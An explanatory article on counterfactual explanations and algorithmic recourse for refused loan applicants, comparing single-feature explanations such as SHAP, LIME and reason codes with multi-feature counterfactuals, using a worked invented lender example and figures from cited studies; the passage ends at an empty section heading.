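# Counterfactual explanations that change several input features at once, and their usefulness for recourse

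## What are counterfactual explanations and recourse?

A counterfactual explanation states how the facts about a person would have had to differ for a computer model to reach a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives a version of the standard example, in which a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Recourse, a related but separate idea, is a person's ability to obtain the decision they want by changing features they can influence. Researchers study both mainly for decisions on credit, hiring, insurance, bail and medical treatment, where a refusal can do real harm and the model may be too complex for anyone to understand.

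The £30,000 example changes a single fact. A multi-feature counterfactual changes two or more facts together, such as a somewhat higher income and a somewhat smaller debt. Single-feature explanations treat the facts one at a time, and lenders in the United States have long sent explanations of this kind to the people they refuse.

### Classifiers, scores and a loan example

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Its inputs are features, such as income or the number of late payments. Most classifiers first compute a score, a number for how strongly the case seems to belong to a class, and then compare it with a threshold. Each possible applicant is a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The points whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other.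 A counterfactual explanation describes a point on the approval side and lists the differences between that point and the applicant's own.

A small invented lender makes this concrete. Its classifier uses three features, all in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.5 × income − debt + 0.5 × savings

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 10. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and savings of 2, which gives 15 − 12 + 1 = 4. The lender refuses, and the applicant is 6 points short. There are also limits to what this person can do about it within a year:

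| Feature | Applicant now | Effect on the score of one thousand more | Largest change within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | +0.5 | up by 6 |
| Debt | 12 | −1 | down by 4 |
| Savings | 2 | +0.5 | up by 6 |

The last column is not part of the classifier. The formula works the same way for an income of 36 as for an income of 100, regardless of which the applicant could reach. The decision boundary here is a flat plane because the score is a weighted sum. In a neural network, or a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, the boundary can bend, and no one can read it off a formula in this way.

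### Where the idea came from

The earliest counterfactual explanations in machine learning changed several features at once. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) addressed a problem in online advertising. Firms wanted to keep their advertisements off objectionable web pages, and the people who ran the classifiers needed to explain why the classifier had flagged a particular page. The features were words, tens of thousands of them or more. Existing methods scored each feature's contribution, but Martens and Provost objected that even the highest-scoring words would not show which combination had led to the decision.

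Their alternative was an irreducible set of words, meaning that removing all of them from the page changes its class but removing only some of them does not. For one page labelled as adult, the set contained six words, among them "welcome", "enter" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because such sites have front pages that greet visitors and ask them to confirm their age. The label changed to non-adult when all six words were removed, but not if any of them stayed. Explanations in their tests often contained about a dozen words, so they usually involved changing several features at once.

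*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) credits Martens and Provost with introducing counterfactual explanations and Wachter and colleagues with making them popular. Wachter and colleagues thought Martens and Provost's method too narrow because it worked only by deleting words and did not extend easily to continuous quantities. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model gave a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have given another score if those variables had taken other stated values while everything else remained constant. They say explicitly that a counterfactual may change several variables, and suggest combining a change in income with a change of career so that the result describes a realistic situation.

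On their account, an ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible. It describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs. Closeness is measured with a distance function, and the choice of function matters a good deal. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of existing work still considers one type of counterfactual for each input, the closest alternative with a different outcome.

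Wachter and colleagues called their counterfactuals "unconditional" because they wanted people to get explanations for favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, whether or not the decisions were fully automated and had legal or similarly significant effects. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation attaches its safeguards to decisions that meet both of those conditions. The explanations were meant to help a person understand a decision, give grounds for contesting it, and show what could change to get a better result later.

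One of Wachter and colleagues' examples changes two variables together. They trained a small neural network on medical records of women of Pima heritage to predict the risk of diabetes from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. For each woman, they then asked what would have to be different for her risk score to be 0.5. In two of the three cases they print, a different insulin level was enough. In the third, the score would be 0.51 if the woman's plasma glucose concentration were 158.3 and her two-hour serum insulin level were 160.5. This explanation does not include a score for changing only one of the two. Wachter and colleagues chose a distance measure that favours changing few variables, because they considered short explanations easier to follow, so another method might well have produced more pairs.

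In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) moved from explaining decisions to helping people change them. They defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering variables within their control, such as income, but not age or marital status. They proposed giving a refused applicant a "flipset", a table in which each row lists a different way to get approved. In their hypothetical example, the applicant could reduce the number of credit cards from five to three or reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000. A third option combines two changes, opening a savings account and opening a retirement account. Ustun and colleagues find these options by integer programming, a form of exact search that can also prove that no permitted change would succeed for a given person.

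### Understanding a refusal and reversing it

*A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two questions that a refused loan applicant may reasonably ask: "Why was I rejected the loan?" and "What can I do to get the loan in the future?" The paper restates the first as which feature values would have led to approval, and the second as which actions would have produced those values. Answering the first takes only access to the classifier, but answering the second also requires some knowledge of the world, in particular how one feature responds when a person acts on another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) had already explained in lay terms that a counterfactual explanation informs people where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

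A second example from Wachter and colleagues shows that a counterfactual can be useful as an explanation even when it is worthless as advice. Another of their networks predicted the first-year grades of law students from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, on a scale where 0 is the average. One Black student had a predicted score of −0.77. The counterfactual was an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.0 and a change of race to white. The student cannot act on this, but it reveals that the prediction depended on race and so gives the student something to contest. Wachter and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part.

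A model that is easy to understand does not guarantee recourse either. Ustun and colleagues audited simple linear models of credit card default and found that some left a number of people with no recourse. They traced the problem to one feature, which recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A refused applicant could easily understand this feature but could not change it. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would have made approval possible again. Recourse also depends on the approval threshold, since a person who has recourse under a lenient threshold may lose it under a stricter one.

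Recourse can also fail to explain a decision. Ustun and colleagues stress that the changes in a flipset do not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction, so an applicant might make the changes listed in one row and be approved without learning what weighed most in the refusal.

Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package of that name, consider counterfactuals that come without any account of how to bring them about unsuitable for recourse in general. Income, for example, tends to rise with a new position or more experience, and by then the applicant is older too. They allow that a counterfactual may still give a hint of the right direction. Wachter and colleagues had defended doing without causal knowledge on practical grounds. They argued that an accurate account of how the variables affect one another is extremely hard to build and harder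 to convey to a lay person, and that a person who only wants to check their records for mistakes does not need it. That defence seems sound for understanding and contesting a decision, but it is weaker for the third purpose, changing the outcome, which is the one that matters for recourse.

### Explanations that take one feature at a time

Single-feature explanations come in three main forms. Reason codes, the oldest and shortest, list the features that counted most against the applicant but don't indicate how far to change them. United States law requires creditors to send these "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. Our invented lender might write only "debt too high, income too low". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) groups reason codes and counterfactuals as "feature-highlighting explanations". Both let the lender avoid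 disclosing the model, and both rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook, such as that a change in a feature corresponds to an action a person can take and that the model will stay the same over time.

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. The best-known method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the applicant. It then adds the applicant's features one at a time and measures how much each changes the expected prediction. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The resulting numbers always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

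For a weighted sum with independent features, each number is simply the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose that the average applicant at the invented lender has an income of 38, a debt of 7 and savings of 8, and so scores 16. The refused applicant's SHAP values are then:

- income: 0.5 × (30 − 38) = −4
- debt: −1 × (12 − 7) = −5
- savings: 0.5 × (2 − 8) = −3

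Together they add up to −12, the difference between 16 and 4. The applicant needs only 6 more points to reach the threshold of 10, but the calculation uses neither number. *Monetizing Explainable AI* describes this difference by saying that counterfactuals explain a decision while feature importance explains a score. In its hiring example, the counterfactual depends on the skill *Python*, which SHAP ranks below other features, even though changing those features might not alter the decision.

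LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, computes its numbers differently. It generates many altered copies of the case, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The fit is only meant to hold close to the original case, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no faithful explanation of this kind may exist if the classifier is very irregular even there.

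Attribution scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the applicant. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping ages into ranges could make a person's age look more or less important. Another choice is what to compare the applicant with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a procedure that compares the refused applicant with applicants who passed, instead of with the average, and takes the feature group with the largest share of the shortfall as the leading candidate reason. The shares add up exactly, but this does not show that the comparison was the right one. A group may also be too broad for a notice, because a large share for revolving credit could mean a high balance or a low limit.

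Attribution and reason codes are closely connected in practice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the most common way to get a short list of features is to keep the few with the highest attribution scores. The applicant then sees only the names of those features, without their scores.

The third form is a what-if on one feature. One varies that feature across its range, holds all the others at the applicant's own values, and records the prediction at each step. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced plots of the resulting curves for individual cases in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, because an average curve can hide large differences between people. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) draws them for heart patients, whose predicted risk falls as maximum heart rate rises,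 more steeply for some than for others. *midr* (2025) explains that curves with different shapes are a sign of interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

Of the three forms, the what-if is the closest to a counterfactual explanation. If the curve crosses the threshold, the crossing point is a counterfactual that changes one feature. For the refused applicant, the income curve is a straight line that rises half a point for every extra thousand dollars, so an income of 34 would give a score of 6. Debt stays at 12 and savings at 2 along the whole line.

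## When is changing one feature not enough?

The refused applicant at the invented lender can raise their income by at most 6 within a year. That raise would take the score from 4 to 7, still short of the threshold of 10. Paying off as much debt as possible would take it to 8, and saving as much as possible would take it to 7. None of the three changes is enough alone, but any two together reach the threshold.

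| Changes, each as large as the year allows | Points gained | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 6 | 3 | 7 | Refuse |
| Debt down by 4 | 4 | 8 | Refuse |
| Savings up by 6 | 3 | 7 | Refuse |
| Income and debt | 7 | 11 | Approve |
| Income and savings | 6 | 10 | Approve |
| Debt and savings | 7 | 11 | Approve |

This applicant needs to change several features only because of the limits. With everything else unchanged, an income of 42, a debt of 6, or savings of 14 would each be enough. In a weighted sum, the points from different features add up, so one feature can make up the whole shortfall if it can change enough. A lender that ignored the limits could send three correct single-feature counterfactuals, none of which the applicant could act on within the year.

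### Interaction

Some classifiers require changes to several features even when there is no limit on how far each one can change. Suppose a second lender approves only people who have savings of at least 8 and no missed payments. An applicant with savings of 2 and one missed payment will still be refused if they only save more, whatever the amount. Getting the missed payment removed, perhaps because the bank recorded it by mistake, doesn't help either if savings stay at 2. The what-if curves for savings and missed payments are both flat, so anyone who looked only at these curves would conclude that neither feature mattered.

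The usual measure of interaction compares four versions of the same applicant:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

f is the classifier's output, and the brackets show which of the two changes the applicant has made. The formula takes the gain from making both changes and subtracts the gain from each change alone. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the second lender's rule gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A rule that required either savings of 8 or a clean record would give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second change adds nothing once the applicant has made the first. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on computing such quantities efficiently, calls the positive case complementarity and the negative case redundancy. A value of zero means the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects.

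The answer can depend on whether f is the score or the decision. For income and debt at the first lender, the scores give 11 − 7 − 8 + 4 = 0, as they must in a weighted sum. The decisions give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the same as for the second lender's rule, because the threshold turns two additive effects on the score into a joint effect on the decision. A lender can therefore truthfully say that its scoring formula contains no interactions and still refuse people who could only get approved by changing two features.

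With more than two features, the interaction between any two may depend on the values of the rest. The common indices therefore average the four-term formula over different settings of the other features. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that a few natural requirements, such as that the scores add up to the total, determine a single set of scores for individual features but allow many for pairs. Two indices can thus use the same four-term formula and still disagree about how strongly the same two features interact.

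Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, gives an example from HELOC, a set of real home equity credit applications that the scoring company FICO released for research. The classifier adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 0.151 against a threshold of 0.50. Luzio compared this person with an accepted applicant at 0.733 and traced the whole gap between them, 2.734 on the model's internal scale, to five features. Changing each feature alone to the accepted applicant's value adds 1.110, 0.291, 0.081, 0.029 and 0.013, for a total of 1.524. Luzio attributes the mismatch to interaction between the features. The refused applicant needed about 1.73 to reach the threshold, so anyone who added up the separate effects would have expected another refusal. The example is poor advice, though, because two of the five features measure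 the age of the applicant's accounts.

### Irreducible sets

Martens and Provost's irreducible sets of words extend to features of any kind. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, begin by choosing a replacement value for every feature, for example the average in the population. A set of features E then explains a decision if it meets two conditions:

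- It is causal: C(I′(E)) ≠ c.
- It is irreducible: C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E.

Here c is the original decision, I is the person's data, and I′(E) is the same data with replacement values for the features in E. In words, replacing the values of all the features in E changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not.

Each pair in the loan example is irreducible. Making all three changes in full would also win approval, with a score of 14, but that set is reducible because the applicant could drop any one of them. This result depends on the size of the changes. Suppose the applicant raises income by 4, cuts debt by 2 and raises savings by 4. Each change is worth 2 points, for a total of exactly 6, so all three are necessary. An applicant might well prefer three moderate changes to two large ones. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' definition doesn't cover such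 trade-offs because it fixes every replacement value in advance.

In *Local Stability of Rankings*, Campbell (2026) asks how small a change to an item's attributes would move it by more than a given number of places. The change may involve several attributes at once, and one combination of changes counts as smaller than another if it is no larger in any attribute and strictly smaller in at least one. The smallest combinations that move the item too far form a boundary, and changes inside it keep the item within the allowed number of places. In Campbell's invented example, a university ranks first among computer science departments with 44 papers in AI and 36 in systems. With four fewer systems papers, it would rank third. Losses in both areas can also have a joint effect. Under the scoring formula, losing three systems papers would drop the university to second and losing two AI papers would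 leave it first, but losing all five would drop it to third.

Campbell asks how well an item deserves its position rather than how a person could improve theirs, but both questions involve finding the smallest combinations of changes that matter. Finding the boundary exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Campbell's algorithm samples possible changes, with a small risk of missing some that would move the item. The method also assumes that everyone else's data stay the same, which is a strong assumption wherever people compete for a fixed number of places.

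An irreducible explanation contains no unnecessary features. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) describe how a company that sold advertising space next to its explanations would have a reason to add unnecessary features to attract more advertisers. They call this practice "spam explanations". Such an explanation would still be causal, and an applicant who followed it would get the loan, but only after making more changes than necessary.

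The drawback of an irreducible set is that if the applicant cannot make one of the changes, the others are by definition not enough to change the decision. Luzio makes this point about recommendations that involve only two or three features, arguing that when one of them cannot change, changing the others rarely changes the decision.

### Necessary and sufficient changes

A change is sufficient if it wins approval by itself, and necessary if approval is impossible without it. In the loan example, no single change is sufficient. None is necessary either, because the other two together are enough without it. Now suppose the applicant could raise savings by only 4, which is worth 2 points. Income and savings together would then bring 5 points, one too few, so paying off debt would be necessary, though still not sufficient. This would be useful to know, because working extra hours would not get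 the applicant the loan unless they also paid off debt.

A change is sufficient if it forms an irreducible set by itself, and necessary if it belongs to every irreducible set. Most changes that matter are neither. They belong to some irreducible sets but not others, and whether one is worth making depends on what else the person changes.

The research literature often applies "necessary" and "sufficient" to the refusal instead of the approval. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) calls a feature's value necessary for a decision if changing that value alone would change the decision. Philosophers and lawyers call this a but-for cause. The value is sufficient if the decision would stay the same whatever happened to the other features. A value is therefore necessary for a refusal if changing it alone is sufficient for approval, and sufficient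 for a refusal if changing it is necessary for approval.

One of their examples has three yes-or-no features with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5. When all three are present, the total is 0.6. Removing the first feature lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the decision. Removing either of the others leaves 0.5, just enough to keep the decision, but removing both leaves 0.4 and changes it. The two minor features are thus an irreducible pair, although neither is a but-for cause and a ranking by weight would put both last.

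### What attribution scores leave out

A feature can have the highest attribution score of all and still belong to no irreducible set. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a case with three features, A, B and C, each equal to 1, and a system that takes action when the following score is at least 1:

score = A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C

The score is 22, and setting any one feature to 0 doesn't change the system's decision to take action. Setting C to 0 leaves a score of 2, and setting only A or only B to 0 leaves 11. The decision changes when both A and B are 0, regardless of C, so the only irreducible set is A and B. SHAP still ranks C first, with 10 points compared with 6 each for A and B, because C adds 20 points when A and B are both present and 10 when only one is. However, C adds these points only to scores that have already reached the threshold.

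One could respond by computing SHAP values for the decision instead of the score. This does fix the problem with C, whose value drops to 0. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then show that the new values still do not reveal what would change the decision. They compare three scoring rules, again with all three features equal to 1 and a threshold of 1:

| Scoring rule | SHAP values for the decision (A, B, C) | Irreducible sets |
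|---|---|---|
| A + B + 10AC + 10BC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A and B together |
| AB | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone; B alone |
| A + B − 2AB − AC − BC + 3ABC | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A alone; B alone; C alone |

The SHAP values are identical in all three rows. Reversing the decision takes two changes under the first rule and one under the second. Under the third, changing even the feature with a SHAP value of 0 can reverse the decision by itself. The values are identical because SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders of the features. Under the third rule, C's positive and negative effects cancel out. Under the other two, A and B each make the whole difference in half of the orders, whether the decision requires both of them or only one.

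Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a classifier on real loan data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeded 23%. For one refused applicant, they allowed only the loan amount and annual income to change. Each had a SHAP value of 0.5, and replacing either with its average value was enough for approval. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but both SHAP values were still 0.5, so the applicant could not have told from them whether one change would be enough.

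Another pair of refused applicants had the same most important features according to SHAP. One had six irreducible sets and the other had fifteen, with only one set in common. Of the 21 sets, 18 contained at least two features. These sets describe what drove the decisions and are not advice, since each feature is replaced with an average whether or not the person could reach it.

A third test used a system that multiplied the outputs of two models, one predicting the probability that a household would donate to a veterans' charity and one predicting the amount. For one household selected for a mailing, an indicator for male veterans had one of the largest SHAP values but appeared in none of the six irreducible sets. The average size of past gifts appeared in all six, even though it had a negative SHAP value in the model for the amount.

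*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution scores can be misleading even about changes to a single feature. The theorem covers every attribution method that meets two conditions, including SHAP. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. For models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, no such method can guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising a given feature would raise or lower the output. An applicant can receive exactly the same scores under two models that behave in opposite ways near that applicant, because the scores also reflect how the models behave far away. Increasing a feature with a positive score may therefore not help,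 and changing a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output.

This worst-case result does not apply to weighted sums, where SHAP gets the direction right, and it does not imply that SHAP misleads most applicants. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found such failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend changing the model's inputs and observing how its output changes, which is also how one finds a counterfactual.

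Mothilal and Tan measured how often changing highly ranked features could change a decision. For 200 test cases from each of three datasets, two on credit and one on income, they took the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and searched for counterfactuals that changed only one of them. On the German credit data, changing any one of these features succeeded in at most half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Allowing all the features outside the top three to change together succeeded almost every time. This comparison is somewhat uneven because the German data have 20 features, so 17 could change instead of one. Changing the top three together worked better than changing one, but still failed for some people when the search had to return more than one counterfactual. Holding a top feature fixed hardly ever prevented the search from finding a counterfactual on the German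 and income data.

In these tests, higher-ranked features still generally changed the decision more often than lower-ranked ones. On the Lending Club data, changing only the loan grade that the platform assigns was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual. Exceptions to the ranking also occur outside lending. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) reports that on data for judging oil and gas prospects, LIME and SHAP sometimes ranked features in a different order from tests of necessity or sufficiency.

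Scoring features by how often they appear in a set of counterfactuals, an alternative that Mothilal and Tan propose, does not solve the problem either. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) finds that such counts cannot distinguish a superfluous feature from one that is necessary or that works only as part of a set. Any method that reduces the sets to one number per feature loses information about which features belong together.

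### How many refused applicants need a joint change

The best evidence on how common the problem is comes from Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. They propose to replace attribution scores with a number that directly measures whether changing a feature helps. The responsiveness score of feature j for a person x is

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = desired decision | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

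where Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes the person could make by acting on feature j alone, together with any automatic consequences, such as growing older while an account ages. If the possible changes are few enough to list, the score is simply the share of them that lead to approval.

In one small example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. This person could cut the number of loans to two, one or none. The classifier approves the person with two loans or none but refuses with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor leads to approval, so the score for the guarantor is 1. Age scores 0 because the person cannot change it at will.

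A high score does not mean that a change is easy. In the loan example, suppose income could rise to any value between 30 and 1,000. Every income from 42 upwards leads to approval, so the responsiveness score is about 0.99. If income can rise only to the one-year limit of 36, the score is 0. Cheon and colleagues suggest a variant that accounts for how hard each change is, but someone has to specify this.

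If all of a person's scores are 0, either no permitted change leads to approval, which makes the refusal a fixed prediction, or approval requires changing two or more features together. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. The applicant in the loan example, who has three zeros, needs a joint change. Cheon and colleagues illustrate a fixed prediction with a classifier that has two features, whether a person is at least 60 and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. The most accurate rule for their invented data approves only people under 60 with that much in savings, so a refused 60-year-old cannot get approved by saving more. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation when a prediction is fixed and alerting the developers or a regulator. Applicants who need a joint change should get a warning not to treat the features as independent.

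To count the people in each group, they used three public lending datasets: the HELOC data (5,842 applicants after cleaning), the German credit data (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268 borrowers). On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum with a threshold, and two models that combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). They then checked which changes could reverse each refusal, ruling out only plainly impossible ones. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of people with any recourse who need a joint change.

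| Data | Model | One feature is enough | Only a joint change works | No recourse | Joint change needed, among those with recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 47.3% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 46.1% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 19.8% |
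| German credit | Random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 32.8% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 22.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

On the HELOC data, about half of the people who could get approved at all would have to change at least two features. On Give Me Some Credit, one in seven or fewer would. With every combination of data and model, some people could get approved only by changing several features together. This is true even for logistic regression, whose score contains no interactions. The German figures are the least certain because each model refused only 175 to 229 people.

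Models with nearly equal accuracy can leave very different shares of refused applicants without recourse. Given one reliable and one unreliable borrower, the three HELOC models rank the reliable one higher between 78.5% and 79.0% of the time. Yet logistic regression leaves 22.2% of refused applicants without recourse, while XGBoost leaves 53.1%.

### Lists without a useful feature

Cheon and colleagues also built the kind of explanations that lenders commonly send. For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, four being the number of reasons that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends. They then checked whether changing any one of the four alone could lead to approval. For logistic regression on the HELOC data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such feature. Across all nine combinations of data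 and model, the share of lists without one ranged from 26.8% to 100% for SHAP and from 41.8% to 100% for LIME.

The limitations of SHAP and LIME explain only part of this. In the HELOC case, 59.0% of refused applicants either had no recourse or needed to change several features at once, so no list of features to change one at a time could have helped them. A useful list was possible for the other 41.0%. SHAP named at least one responsive feature for 22.7% of all refused applicants, or just over half of those it could have helped, and LIME did so for 7.3%, or fewer than one in five. On the German data, the failure is clearly due to the methods. With logistic regression, 74.2% of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP did not name such a feature for any of them.

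Leaving out features that nobody can change helps only a little on the HELOC data. For logistic regression, the share of useless lists falls from 77.3% to 70.3% with SHAP and from 92.7% to 76.8% with LIME. Even a list that contains a responsive feature usually contains unresponsive ones too, and the applicant cannot tell them apart.

Lists based on responsiveness scores avoid this because they include only features that can lead to approval by themselves. But each score covers only one feature, so applicants who need to change several features together get no list. For logistic regression on the HELOC data, these applicants make up 36.8% of those refused, compared with 41.0% who do get a list. Responsiveness scores are a better way to choose single-feature explanations, but they do not replace multi-feature counterfactuals.

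A list may include a feature that would work if changed and still not help, because it does not give the amount or direction of the change. Cheon and colleagues examined this with XGBoost on a version of Give Me Some Credit that kept exact amounts, drawing 500 possible changes for each feature a person could act on. Credit utilisation, the proportion of available credit in use, appeared in 32.3% of SHAP's lists. One applicant with a utilisation of 0.99 could get approved by reducing it to between 0.651 and 0.677 or to below 0.504, but not by reducing it to a value between those ranges, such as 0.55.

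Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP lists and was responsive in 20.6% of those. In 10.7% of cases, only a lower income would have led to approval. One applicant who earned $4,100 a month would have had to earn at least $581 less. Few people who saw "income" on a list of reasons would guess this, and a lender should probably treat it as a defect in the model rather than pass it on as advice. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one feature that was responsive, led to approval at every value past some point, and had to change in the direction people would expect. No list consisted entirely of such features.

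### How far the figures can be trusted

Cheon and colleagues present their shares as best cases, because they ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. Actual applicants are also limited by time and money. Accounting for those limits would move some people from the first group in the table to the second, as happened to the applicant in the loan example, and others from the second group to the third. So the share with single-feature recourse can only fall, the share with no recourse can only rise, and the joint-only share could rise or fall.

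Some of the constraints are debatable. For the German data, Cheon and colleagues treat the size and duration of the loan as unchangeable, although an applicant can often ask for a smaller loan, so recourse may be less rare than it looks. For the HELOC data, they allow the average age of a person's accounts to rise, though this takes years and Luzio classes it as something an applicant cannot do. The figures are therefore best cases only if you accept the list of permitted changes.

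The main results also come from simplified data. To check every possible change exactly, Cheon and colleagues converted amounts into yes-or-no features. For example, monthly income became three features for whether it is at least $3,000, $5,000 or $10,000, so the classifier treats incomes of $3,100 and $4,900 as the same. Different cut-offs could well move people between the groups.

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) remove some of these restrictions in *Responsiveness Verification*. They define responsiveness as the probability that a randomly chosen permitted change leads to the desired output, where the change may involve several features at once, exact amounts and uncertain side effects. Because nobody can list all such changes, they draw a random sample and query the model for each. It takes 299 draws without a success to conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that fewer than 1% of the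 permitted changes would work. This does not prove that the refusal is fixed, because an approval that depends on a precise combination of values could make up much less than 1% of the possibilities and still be within the applicant's reach.

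## What makes a counterfactual close?

Without the one-year limits, the refused applicant at the invented lender could make up the missing 6 points by changing income, debt or savings alone, or by changing a combination of them. A counterfactual explanation should describe the closest of these changes. But 12 thousand dollars more income and 6 thousand dollars less debt are different kinds of change, and the classifier doesn't determine which is smaller. Someone has to choose a distance, a rule that combines all the differences between two applicants into one number. That choice often determines whether the explanation mentions one feature or several.

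### Three ways to measure a change

The simplest distance counts the changed features. If x is the applicant's data, x′ the counterfactual's, and the subscript k stands for one feature, then

L0 = the number of features for which x′ₖ ≠ xₖ

The three single-feature changes each have an L0 of 1, as does a rise in income to 1,000. L0 measures sparsity and ignores the size of each change, so it cannot identify one closest counterfactual here.

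Two other distances measure size as well:

L1 = Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / sₖ

L2 = √( Σ ((x′ₖ − xₖ) / sₖ)² )

The scale sₖ is the amount of change in feature k that counts as one unit. L1 is the sum of the scaled changes. L2, the Euclidean or straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the lender uses scales of 10 for income, 2 for debt and 5 for savings, because incomes vary more among its applicants than savings or debts do.

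| Distance | Closest counterfactual without limits | Closest within the year's limits |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Any one feature, by enough (1) | Any two features, by enough (2) |
| L1 | Income +12 (1.2) | Income +6, savings +6 (1.8) |
| L2 | Income +8.5, debt −0.7, savings +2.1 (1.01) | Income +6, debt −1.2, savings +3.7 (1.11) |

The numbers in brackets are the distances. Under L1, a unit of change in any feature adds the same distance, so the best plan takes all the points from the feature that adds the most per unit. One unit of income is 10 thousand dollars and adds 5 points, compared with 2.5 for a unit of savings and 2 for a unit of debt. Income alone therefore makes up the whole shortfall. With the limits, income stops at +6, which adds 3 points, and the other 3 come from savings, the next best feature. For any weighted sum, the best plan under L1 changes features one at a time in this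 way, moving to the next only when the previous one has reached its limit.

Under L2, small changes cost almost nothing. A change of one unit adds 1 to the sum of squares, but a change of a tenth of a unit adds only 0.01, so it pays to spread the work. When there are no limits, the closest counterfactual for a weighted sum with weights wₖ changes each feature by

shortfall × wₖsₖ² / Σ wⱼ²sⱼ²

For income this is 6 × 0.5 × 100 / 35.25, or about 8.5. Every feature with a nonzero weight changes at least slightly. A lender that used L2 with a hundred such features would have to list a hundred changes for each applicant.

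A counterfactual can therefore change several features just because of how distance is measured. Without limits, the L2 counterfactual in the table contains three changes, and dropping any of them would leave the applicant just short of approval. A larger rise in income would have been enough by itself. An applicant who receives the three changes cannot tell whether they need all three or whether the lender's distance formula spread one change over three features.

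### Where the scales come from

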